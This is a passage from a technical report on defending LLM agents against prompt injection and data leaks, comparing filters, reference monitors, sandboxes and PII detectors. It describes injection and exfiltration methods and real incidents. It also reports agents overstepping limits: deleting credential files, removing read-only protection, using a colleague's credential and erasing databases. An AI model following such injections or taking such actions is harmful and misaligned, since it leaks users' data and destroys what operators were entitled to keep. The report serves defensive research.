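*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. All twelve failed, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Four of the defences were filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

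Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors couldn't flag such texts, especially out of context, without raising many more false alarms. You would expect this if the difference between an attack and a request is who wrote it. The percentages show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of security. They don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a real product, because the attackers had more computing power and more information about the defences than most outsiders would have.

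Later work hasn't overturned this finding. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that text filters are efficient but can't give robust guarantees against sophisticated attacks. They also note that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to find effective wording, while most evaluations of defences still rely on hand-written templates.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have about an 80% chance of at least one success, though the real chance depends on the model and the attacker. The competition tested models rather than filters, but repeated attempts make a success more likely against either.

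### Injections on the open web

Attackers on the open web have so far been much less skilled than the ones in these tests. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google's researchers searched the archive for known injection phrases, used Gemini to assess the matches and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted an injection.

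The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions meant to keep AI systems away from a site. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete the reader's files, but Google considered these crude. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell how much this increase matters. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything attackers send to private inboxes.

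In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and got 27,860 matches. After checking the context, they confirmed 12,075 injections, so more than half of the matches were false alarms. The injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000. If injections were that rare in the illustrative example, only about 1 alarm in 1,300 would be real.

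Site operators had placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites. Many are silly requests or attempts to stop an AI system from using the page, such as instructions to return random numbers. When Khodayari and colleagues tested injections on 13 models, smaller models given plain text complied up to 8% of the time. Compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

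Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their data, including further cases from two other search services. This suggests that a short list of patterns could catch most injections an agent meets on the web. However, they found the injections by searching for known phrases, so their data can't show how many use unfamiliar wording. The web-wide figure is also a poor estimate for a support desk, because an attacker who wants a company's customer records will write to that company.

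### When a filter is worth having

Filters are most useful against attackers who don't try very hard. Meta argues that less motivated attackers use common techniques, which are easy to detect, and that a filter makes attacks harder because the text has to get past both the filter and the model. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A small classifier takes little compute to run, and the operator can add it without changing the model.

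A single alarm from a filter means little when nearly all alarms are false, but a series of them from one account gives staff a reason to investigate. Meta recommends using Prompt Guard to spot repeat attackers and patterns of misuse. The operator can do this without blocking anything, and then a false alarm takes some staff time but doesn't lose a customer's ticket.

Checking in stages, as Google did, can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the harness sends the 10,094 flagged documents from the illustrative example to a second filter with the same error rates. If the two filters made mistakes independently, about 190 alarms would remain, few enough for staff to read, and 90 of them would be real. But the second filter would also discard about five real injections, and the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both filters inspect the same text.

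A filter can also act where a reference monitor has nothing to check, such as on the hotel listing that tells the agent to recommend that hotel. Khodayari and colleagues found roughly 1,500 similar injections, meant to manipulate somebody's reputation, on real websites. If a filter recognises such an instruction, the harness can remove it before the model reads the page. A filter can't detect a review that is merely false this way, because the review contains no instruction.

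## Can a content filter keep personal data from leaking?

A content filter can remove many of the names, card numbers and addresses in a text, but it misses some, and it can't determine whether a particular recipient should have them. Personal data is still easier to detect than prompt injection, because a filter can recognize a card number regardless of who wrote it. A sentence about copying refund emails may be a request or an attack, depending on who wrote it.

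Some strings of digits are ambiguous without context. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector built at Cisco that should flag "4111 1111 1111 1111" when the text calls it a credit card number, but not when the text calls it an order number. A detector can usually recognise an email address from its format alone, but it needs nearby words about banking or payments to recognise a bank account number.

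### Patterns, names and language models

The simplest detectors search for a pattern, such as 16 digits, and then apply a checksum, which for card numbers is the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the detector doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the resulting digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. The number above gives 30, so it passes even if it's an order number. About one in ten random 16-digit strings would pass.

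A checksum can also cause misses, because a card number with one mistyped digit fails the check but still reveals the other 15 digits. Hsu and Berlin's detector therefore flags anything the text presents as a card number and leaves checksums to a later step.

Names don't follow a fixed pattern, so filters can look for them with named-entity recognition, which uses a trained model to label the people, organisations and places in a sentence. Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines this with pattern matching.

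Newer detectors are language models adapted to find personal data. The GLiNER family lets the operator choose at run time which categories to look for. OpenAI's Privacy Filter (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*) has eight fixed categories, including people, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It can run on a laptop, but changing its categories requires more training. An operator can also ask a general-purpose model to list the personal data in a text, which costs more.

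### How much current tools catch

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five personal data detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Recall is the share of real identifiers that a detector finds, precision is the share of its detections that are real, and F1 combines the two. The highly sensitive data includes religion, health and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1 | Recall on highly sensitive data |
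|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while Claude found 84%. The test's 51 types of data include some that many operators wouldn't want to remove, such as job titles and cities. Vats and colleagues warn that synthetic text may state a person's religion or illness more clearly than real text does. Much of Privacy Filter's 57% came from its broad label for account numbers, and it still had difficulty with categories such as religion.

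Presidio did no better in *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), with a precision of 15.2% and a recall of 12.7%. It found none of the 23 credit card numbers. A detection counted only if it matched the exact start, end and type of the labelled text, so flagging the right number plus one extra character would get no credit.

Hsu and Berlin's results are more useful for choosing a threshold. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged a given category in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured recall on a multilingual test set. A dash means they had no suitable comparison.

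| Type of data | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Passport number | 96.7% | – | 82.5% | – |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | – |

These figures use Cisco's own labels, which favour Cisco's detector. The original labels count "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as disclosing a passport number, although it never mentions a passport. Under those labels, the Cisco detector's recall on social security numbers falls from 92.3% to 23.7%, with no change in its output. Two language models that reviewed a sample of such disputes agreed with Cisco's labels about 70% of the time. Recall figures from two vendors are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same labels.

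Recall also depends on the language. For card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels cover, Cisco's detector found 100% in English, 65.3% in Hindi and 65.4% in Telugu. NVIDIA's found 65.5%, 41.1% and 50.6% respectively. Combining methods may help. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) paired pattern matching with a language model for 13 regional settings with little training data. The combination's F1 score was 17% higher than that of language models alone.

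An operator can also train a detector on its own text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that a small model outperformed the untuned Privacy Filter once it was trained on about 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, depending on the kind of text. A support desk could probably label that many tickets in a few days.

### Masking, tokenisation and blocking

When the filter finds personal data, one option is for the harness to mask it by replacing each value with a label. A log entry might then read "[NAME] lives at [ADDRESS]". Masking suits logs and statistics, but the support agent can't look up an account number that the harness has masked.

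Tokenisation, in the data-protection sense, replaces each value with a reversible stand-in. The model might read that CUSTOMER_1 wants a refund to ACCOUNT_1 and use the same labels in its email reply. The harness keeps the list of real values and puts them back before it sends the email. But if a prompt injection has changed the recipient, the harness would fill in the real account number for the attacker, so it should restore the values only after a reference monitor has approved the recipient.

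Blocking stops the whole message, so it is the safest response to a real leak but the most annoying when the alarm is false. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may redact public organisations, sample passwords and harmless strings of random characters. Mislabelling the type of data can also matter. In one of Hsu and Berlin's examples, GLiNER2 labelled a German customer's card number as a phone number, and a company might record phone numbers but not block them.

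### How misses add up

If misses are independent, a detector with 95% recall misses at least one identifier in nearly a quarter of messages that contain five. The chance of catching all *n* identifiers in a message is *rⁿ*, where *r* is the recall, and 0.95⁵ is about 77%. The last column uses 24 identifiers because records in the REDACT test contain 24 on average.

| Recall | 1 identifier | 5 identifiers | 24 identifiers |
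|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 8% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 29% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A detector with 95% recall would leave at least one identifier in about 2,260 of 10,000 messages that contain five each. To remove every identifier from 99% of the messages, it would need 99.8% recall.

In practice, misses tend to cluster. A detector that does badly in Telugu may miss every identifier in a Telugu message and none in an English one. More messages would then be clean than the table suggests, but each of the others would expose more identifiers, mostly those of the same group of customers.

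The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to get past the filter. A prompt injection could make the agent spell out a card number in words or encode it in a link, and a filter that searches for 16 digits would miss it.

### The right data for the wrong recipient

Even if a filter detected every piece of personal data, that wouldn't determine who should receive it. A courier needs Ana's address to deliver her parcel, but an advertiser has no right to it, and the address is the same text in both messages. If the filter removes addresses, the courier can't deliver the parcel, but if it allows them, the advertiser gets Ana's address too.

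The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. She argued in 2004 that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its context, rather than on whether it stays secret. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. A filter that receives only the text can identify the type of information and perhaps the person it is about, but it usually can't work out the sender, the recipient or the conditions.

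Some disclosures also contain no identifier. "We'll deliver after your Tuesday dialysis" reveals an illness without a name or number, and in the earlier example, the agent's answer of "today" or "tomorrow" reveals whether somebody has paid a bill. Identifying details can also be spread across messages. *CAMP* (2026) classes Presidio among the tools that mask each turn of a conversation separately. Such a tool could let through a customer's town in one message and her employer in the next, although the two together might identify her.

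### Personal data in tool arguments

Dong and colleagues tested whether agents copy personal data into a tool call that shouldn't contain it. The agent had to draft a product offer, and its input included an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In most sessions, an untrusted source claimed in a memo that the tool needed these details, for instance to pass a compliance review. The agent had permission to see the data but not to put it in this call.

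The experiment tested five DeepSeek and Claude models under every combination of six levels of pressure and four privacy rules, for a total of 120 sessions. In 60 of them, at least one protected value appeared in the arguments, and those sessions exposed an average of 3.25 of the four values. When the prompt included a privacy rule, 40 of 90 sessions still leaked. The strictest rule, which was worded to override any memo, reduced leaks to 8 of 30 sessions. All eight involved Claude models, and the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing under that rule.

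These rates come from a single invented task, with one session for each combination of model, pressure and rule, so they don't rank the models reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 5 of 24, but the software could read the arguments in only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the other 10 as free of leaks. The experiment recorded the calls without running them, so no data reached an outsider.

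A personal data filter could easily miss these leaks, since Privacy Filter has no category for gender, income or occupation. Checking the model's explanations wouldn't be reliable either, because the DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without once writing that they were making an exception to the rule.

Dong and colleagues propose a reference monitor that checks whether each value may go to this destination for this purpose. It works like this:

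1. The operator registers each tool with its destination and the fields it may receive. The current task determines the purpose, and the model can't change any of these settings.
2. The monitor rejects unknown tools and unlisted fields.
3. It searches the arguments for exact copies of protected values, for planted marker strings, and for results of registered calculations. If the operator has registered the rule that turns an income of $175,000 into "premium", the monitor treats "premium" as income data.
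4. It compares each match with the purposes, destinations and fields permitted for that value. In the main configuration, one violation blocks the whole call.

For the support agent, the monitor could allow Ana's address in the courier's delivery field and block it in a call to an advertising service. It already has the address from her record, so it doesn't have to infer whether a string is an address. It does need provenance labels, which Dong and colleagues assume are complete.

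The monitor has had only a basic test. Dong and colleagues replayed calls based on 12 of the sessions, and it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and ran all 3 permitted ones. This shows that the code follows its rules, but not how well it would work with a live agent. The monitor can't detect paraphrases or calculations that nobody registered, so "lives near the cathedral" would get through. An operator could have a language model judge whether each disclosure suits its context, but *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that running such checks over an agent's whole record can be costly.

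### Giving the model less data

An agent can't leak data that it never received. The simplest way to apply this is permission-scoped retrieval, in which a database query runs with the rights of the person the agent is serving. The harness could take Ana's customer number from her login and add it to every `query_customers` call. If an injection then made the agent request Ben's record, the query would return nothing. This works only if Ana has logged in, because the sender's address on an email doesn't prove who wrote it. Permission-scoped retrieval also doesn't stop the agent from sending Ana's data to somebody else.

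*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which limits the data further, to what one task requires. Despite its name, AgentSandbox mainly divides up information rather than confining code. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, a "data minimiser" passes selected details to a temporary agent, which deals with the outside services and is then deleted. Other filters check the temporary agent's messages and its final answer. The temporary agent could, for example, book a flight without receiving the user's social security number.

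Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 4.34% of the time on average, and the agent completed 82% of ordinary tasks. They report an attack success rate of 58.84% without a defence, but the four results in their table average 44.35%. The test used one standard prompt injection and didn't measure how much personal data leaked. AgentSandbox's minimiser depends on a model that follows automatically tuned prompts, so it can misjudge what a task needs.

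A filter that can only share or withhold a detail may be too crude. A travel company needs to know roughly where a trip starts, but not the traveller's street. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a "firewall" that makes such details less specific. A language model with rules for the type of task rewrites the user's data before the assistant reads it, so a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". This model never receives messages from the outside company's agent, so that agent can't persuade it to reveal more.

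In a second firewall, a language model converts the outside agent's messages into fixed fields, such as a price or a star rating, and ordinary code discards anything that doesn't fit. Names could still contain an instruction, so the assistant receives a stand-in such as "hotel_3", and the harness restores the real name in the reply.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on 864 privacy and security attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 84.68% to 10.20% overall and from 88.51% to 7.77% in travel, where the assistant covered about as much of the task as before. Rewriting the user's data without the second firewall lowered the travel rate only to 29.33%, because the assistant still had some private details that an outside agent could persuade it to share.

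The design would be harder to apply to a support desk. Hotel bookings fit into fixed fields, but a complaint may not. The first firewall is also safe from manipulation only if the stored data contains nothing an attacker wrote. Support databases usually keep old tickets alongside customer records, so an injection in a ticket could reach the model that decides how much to reveal.

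## Which layer governs which risk?

A layer governs a risk if it observes the event that decides whether the harm happens, has the information to judge that event, and can stop it. A layer that does not meet all three conditions may still limit the risk by making the harm rarer or smaller. A layer that neither governs nor limits a risk is blind to it. These terms assume that the layer works as intended and has a sensible policy.

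The deciding event is the last step at which something can still prevent the harm. For a stolen customer record, this is usually the moment the record leaves the company's systems. The malicious ticket isn't the deciding event, because it comes earlier and the model may ignore it. An alert ten minutes after the email has gone, even an accurate one, comes too late to prevent the harm.

A security layer often detects the relevant event but lacks the information to determine whether to allow it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a "semantic gap" between the level at which people express a policy and the level at which software can enforce it. For example, an operating system can restrict which files a browser writes, but only the browser has enough information to decide which cookies to send to which website.

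You can test whether a layer lacks the information it needs to govern a risk by looking for a harmful situation and a harmless one that give it exactly the same input. If such a pair exists, the layer can't govern the risk, because it has to treat both situations alike and will be wrong about one of them.

### Records emailed to an outside address

Suppose a ticket contains an injected instruction to email a list of customers to the attacker. The support agent reads the ticket, queries the database and proposes a `send_email` call with the attacker's address.

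A content filter may detect the injection in the ticket or the account numbers in the outgoing email. But the company might send the same list to its auditors every month in an identical email, so the filter can limit this risk but not govern it. The sandbox cannot observe the email being sent, because `send_email` runs in the harness.

The reference monitor receives the recipient's address before the harness sends the email. A rule that allows only customers' addresses and the company's own domain stops the email, whatever the ticket said. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipient allowlist as an example of a deterministic guarantee, because it makes it impossible to send private data to an address the attacker controls.

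This guarantee holds only if the attacker's address isn't on the list, and an attacker could easily be a customer. Even a legitimate recipient can receive the wrong data. In another example from Qu, Xu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and an injection in a log file adds passwords and other secrets to the report. The recipient is correct, so the rule also has to check where the contents came from.

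### Records posted by a script

Now suppose the injection makes the model write a Python script that adds up refunds and posts the customer records to the attacker's website. The deciding event is the script's attempt to open a network connection.

By then the monitor has already approved the call to `run_python`. The monitor or a filter could have searched the script for web addresses, but either could miss an address that the script puts together while it runs. The recipient rule for email doesn't apply, because the script never calls `send_email`.

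Egress control in the sandbox stops the connection without having to detect the customer records or determine the script's purpose. The refund script has no legitimate use for the network, so the sandbox can block all its connections without blocking a harmless one.

A coding agent that downloads software packages needs some network connections, so its sandbox can block only traffic to destinations that aren't on the allowlist. An allowed service may still pass data on. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes this as a failure of complete mediation, because restricting the agents' direct connections left an indirect one open.

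### Another customer's phone number in a reply

The third case involves no attacker. Ana asks about her refund, and the agent's database search also returns the record of Ben, who has the same surname. The agent writes a helpful reply to Ana but includes Ben's phone number as the one the company will call.

The recipient rule allows the email because Ana's address is correct. The sandbox again cannot detect the problem. A personal data filter can recognise a phone number, but Ana's own number would be acceptable in the same sentence. If the filter receives only the text, it cannot tell whose number it is, so it must either allow both numbers or block both.

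If the harness also gives the filter Ana's record, the filter can flag any phone number that belongs neither to Ana nor to the company. This should catch an exact copy of Ben's number, but it may miss a number written out in words. *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance*, a practitioner's blog post, lists personal data returned to the wrong user among the failures to expect without output filters. Adding a filter prevents that failure only if the filter can distinguish the right user from the wrong one.

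Permission-scoped retrieval makes the decision earlier, at the database query, and keeps Ben's record from reaching the model. It applies a reference monitor's rule to reading data instead of sending it. It doesn't help when the data arrives by another route, such as the agent's memory. Qu, Xu and colleagues describe an agent that retrieves one user's private budget and then includes it in a reply to a different user in a later session.

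A monitor that labels data with its permitted readers could also block the reply to Ana, along with any harmless reply the agent wrote after opening Ben's record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem "label explosion", because nearly everything eventually carries every label and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to allow.

### The seven risks and three layers

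The table applies the definition to the seven risks from the start of the report. Its entries are for an ordinary agent loop in which the harness runs tools such as `send_email` and the sandbox contains only the code that the agent runs.

| Risk | Reference monitor | Sandbox | Content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked instructions | Limits: it can refuse forbidden calls that follow, but the model has already accepted the instruction | Limits: it restricts what hijacked code can reach | Limits: it catches familiar wording, but the same words may be legitimate from somebody else |
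| Unauthorised tool action | Governs: it has the user, tool and arguments before the call runs | Blind: the harness runs these tools outside it | Limits: it may flag suspicious arguments, but text alone doesn't establish permission |
| Data leaving through a permitted channel | Governs tool calls, if its rules cover the recipient and the source of the data | Governs connections from running code to unlisted destinations | Limits: it finds recognisable data and misses encoded data |
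| Harmful code execution | Limits: it can refuse to run code, but can't predict everything a program will do | Governs damage outside the boundary; only limits damage inside it | Limits: it catches known dangerous commands |
| Personal data disclosed in text | Governs which records the agent can read; can't judge the wording of a reply | Blind: the reply leaves through the harness | Limits: it finds many identifiers, but usually can't tell who may receive them |
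| Authorised action nobody wanted | Blind: the call satisfies every rule | Limits: it confines the damage, and snapshots can undo some of it | Blind: the text may contain nothing suspicious |
| Misleading answer with no action | Blind: there is no improper call to refuse | Blind: no code needs to run | Limits: it can remove a planted instruction but not a false claim |

A different design can change an entry. For instance, if the harness runs each tool in its own sandbox, the sandbox can also limit unauthorised tool actions. An approval rule can let the monitor stop an unwanted action, but the person who answers the request then decides whether to allow it.

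### Comparison with two other classifications

Qu, Xu and colleagues don't start from kinds of control. They liken an agent to a compiler, which turns a programmer's source code into instructions for a machine and has to preserve its meaning. An agent similarly turns a user's request into operations on a computer. They propose four properties that must hold together for the operations to match the request:

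- **Instruction Integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user, or to outside material that the user has told the agent to follow.
- **Data Flow Integrity:** data in a tool call goes only where its source permits, and the marks on sensitive data persist between sessions.
- **Judgment Integrity:** manipulative text that is irrelevant to a task doesn't change the agent's decisions about it.
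- **Tool Integrity:** each tool does what it declares, with no hidden side effects.

They rated eleven defences on these properties and found none that fully covers all four. Their ratings mostly match the table. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model, gets partial credit for the first three properties because it removes some injections. NemoClaw, which confines the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, gets partial credit for Tool Integrity and none for the others. They credit the monitor Progent with deterministic control over the arguments its policy covers, but not with any protection of the agent's judgement.

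The classifications differ on hijacked instructions, which no layer in the table governs. Qu, Xu and colleagues rate Instruction Integrity as fully enforced in CaMeL, because CaMeL plans its steps from the user's request before reading anything untrusted. The rating is fair, but CaMeL enforces this property by changing the agent loop, whereas the table covers controls around an ordinary one.

Qu, Xu and colleagues also give NemoClaw no credit for Data Flow Integrity, even though its sandbox restricts egress. Their definition of the property requires tracking sensitive data through the agent, which a sandbox doesn't do. But a sandbox with no network access still prevents the script from posting the records, so an operator should count it as protection against this route.

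Tool Integrity covers the danger that a permitted tool is itself unsafe, which is easy to miss in the table. Suppose an operator installs an image generator that secretly copies login keys. A monitor would approve the call because generating an image is permitted, and the theft would happen inside the tool. This counts as harmful code execution in the table, and a sandbox around the tool is the best of the three defences. Qu, Xu and colleagues rate sandboxing as only partial protection because the tool can still misuse whatever the sandbox lets it reach. They cite an audit of 42,447 agent add-ons that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

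The four properties don't cover unwanted actions that happen without an attack. To argue that the properties are jointly sufficient, Qu, Xu and colleagues go through every stage at which an adversary could corrupt an agent's work. If an agent misjudges the scope of an honest request and deletes the wrong file, no adversary is involved and the deletion still traces back to the user's instruction, so all four properties could hold.

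*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and uses "layer" to mean a part of the agent. Its seven layers are the model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the software supply chain and governance. Filters, sandboxes and permission limits all appear under tools, so the survey's coverage map can't show which of them governs a risk. However, its notes on individual defences are consistent with the table. For instance, they state that sandboxing doesn't prevent injection.

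The survey also considers the time between planting an attack and the harm, which the table leaves out. Chu combines the seven layers with four classes of delay to get 28 cells, and finds no published defence in seven of them, three of which contain documented attacks. The map shows the coverage claimed for each defence rather than how well it works, and one person assigned all the papers to cells. Still, delays clearly matter for a monitor with rules about earlier events. If the monitor's history is erased at the end of each session, an injection that stays in the agent's memory until a later session can avoid those rules.

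Chu also argues that a control in one layer cannot detect or block an attack in another. The proof assumes that the control receives input only from its own layer and that the attack's payload appears only in the other, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. Real attacks often cross layers. An injection stored in memory must trigger a tool call or network connection to steal data, and a rule restricting email recipients blocks the resulting email wherever the injection came from. A control on the action that would cause the harm can therefore cover attacks that enter through many layers.

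### Real cases

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven attacks, including one on the coding agent Devin that closely resembles the Python example. After a prompt injection, Devin used its command shell and web browser to send secrets to an attacker's server. Egress control in the sandbox would govern the shell's connections, but it would cover the browser only if the browser's traffic also passed through it. Otherwise, the operator would need a monitor for web requests.

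An attack on Cursor, another coding agent, began with a malicious ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. Cursor then leaked secrets from the project, and could leak personal files such as cloud credentials from elsewhere on the user's computer. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have kept the cloud credentials out of reach, but Cursor could still have read the project's own secrets, so preventing their leak would also have required egress control. The attack worked only if the user had switched off approval for the Jira tool or for Cursor's actions in general. Small changes in wording got past the model's own safeguards.

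An attacker could exploit a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac in two steps. First, a malicious document or web page put instructions into ChatGPT's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server. A monitor could have refused to store memories that came from untrusted material. A sandbox around code that ChatGPT runs would not have stopped the leak, because the app itself loaded the image. The app needed its own rule about which servers it could contact.

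Two other attacks show that a filter can sometimes govern a risk. On DeepSeek's website, a malicious file made the chatbot produce text that the user's browser ran as a program, which let the attacker take over the user's account. In Terminal DiLLMa, a model's output contained hidden control codes that a command-line terminal executed. Both attacks depend on how other software interprets particular characters, so code that removes or neutralises those characters before the text is displayed can stop them without having to determine who wrote the text or what it means. The code has to cover every format in which the text might appear. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers this difficult when the same output may go to browsers, terminals and text viewers.

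Claude Code has had two flaws in which the check came too late. When a user opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asked whether they trusted it. Rashidi confirmed the details of both flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, which scores severity from 0 to 10:

| Flaw | What could happen before the user agreed | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Code from the project could run | 8.8 | 1.0.111 |
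| CVE-2026-21852 | A malicious project could send out data, including Anthropic API keys | 7.5 | 2.0.65 |

The user's answer was the right information for this decision, but the question came too late because the decisive event happened while the harness was still opening the project. A monitor that checked only the model's later tool calls would also have been too late. A sandbox around all of Claude Code, with restricted egress, could have limited the damage from both flaws, but one around only the model's shell commands probably wouldn't have.

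### Authorised actions that nobody wanted

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more than the user asked. In one test, a user asks an agent to tidy up a folder that holds two project files, two junk files and `.env.old`, which contains the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. Three of the four agent products in this test destroyed the credentials.

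An action is overeager if it falls outside the set *A* of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads data listed in advance as sensitive. A monitor doesn't have *A*, so it enforces a policy that permits some other set *P*, and it allows every overeager action inside *P*. It can prevent more of these actions only if somebody changes *P* to match more closely what the user meant.

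The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and the full experiment included about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. Qu, Zhang and colleagues switched off the agents' permission checks, so the results show what the agents tried to do rather than what a well-guarded product would allow. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except that one stated the authorised scope. On Claude Code, removing that statement raised the rate of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1%. The reported p-value of 0.00024 is what you would get if 13 scenarios changed for the worse and none for the better, so the direction is clear but the exact rate is fairly uncertain. On the models that several products shared, removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

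They present this mainly as a warning to benchmark builders, because a prompt that states the scope tests whether an agent can match its actions to a list, not whether it can work out the limits itself. For operators, stating the scope is also an easy improvement, since an instruction like "delete only temporary files" is likely to reduce accidents.

The harness made an even bigger difference. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had overeager rates between 0.2% and 4.5%, while the other three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. Asking works because only the user knows what they wanted, but it requires that they still read the questions.

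Stating the scope in the prompt doesn't enforce it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user and supply the tool results from there. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. It could report the problem or remove the protection and carry on. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited removing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still removed it in some cases.

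The agent could remove the protection in that scenario, so it wasn't tamper-proof in Anderson's sense. If the operator made the file read-only from outside the sandbox, the agent could ask for access but couldn't grant it to itself. In another scenario, the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox would prevent this too.

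These measures turn some unwanted actions into unauthorised ones, which a monitor or sandbox can stop. They work only for mistakes that somebody foresaw. Lim and Neo found that about seven in ten of their 900 continuations received the lowest possible score for overeagerness, so serious cases seem to be uncommon. But a rare mistake can do serious damage. Qu, Zhang and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that in 2026 erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with the backup on the same storage volume. A backup that the agent can't reach works even if nobody foresaw the mistake, so it is probably the best protection against destructive ones, though it can't reverse a payment.

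Nobody seems to have measured how many overeager actions a good permission system would catch. Rashidi found no access-control paper in his survey that addresses the problem, and he suggests replaying the recorded actions against existing systems. PORTICO, one candidate, withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it is finished. This could stop an agent from using an old permission for a new purpose, but not from deleting too much during a cleanup.

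### Misleading answers

Qu, Xu and colleagues give a definition of Judgment Integrity that makes the problem of misleading answers more precise. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material that the agent has to read, and *J(q, d)* the agent's decision. An attacker adds some text *δ* to the material. If *δ* makes no difference to the right answer, it should make no difference to the agent's answer either:

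*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. An author adds a sentence claiming that leading experts regard the paper as the best in its field. This doesn't change the quality of the research, so the agent's score should stay the same. If the score rises, a reference monitor has no forbidden action to block, because the agent was supposed to read the paper and score it. An injection detector may also miss the sentence, since it contains no instruction.

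None of the defences that Qu, Xu and colleagues examined guarantees this property. It is harder to protect than a tool call because the agent can't do the job without reading the untrusted material. Testers can at least measure failures by giving an agent the same papers with and without the added praise and comparing the scores it gives.

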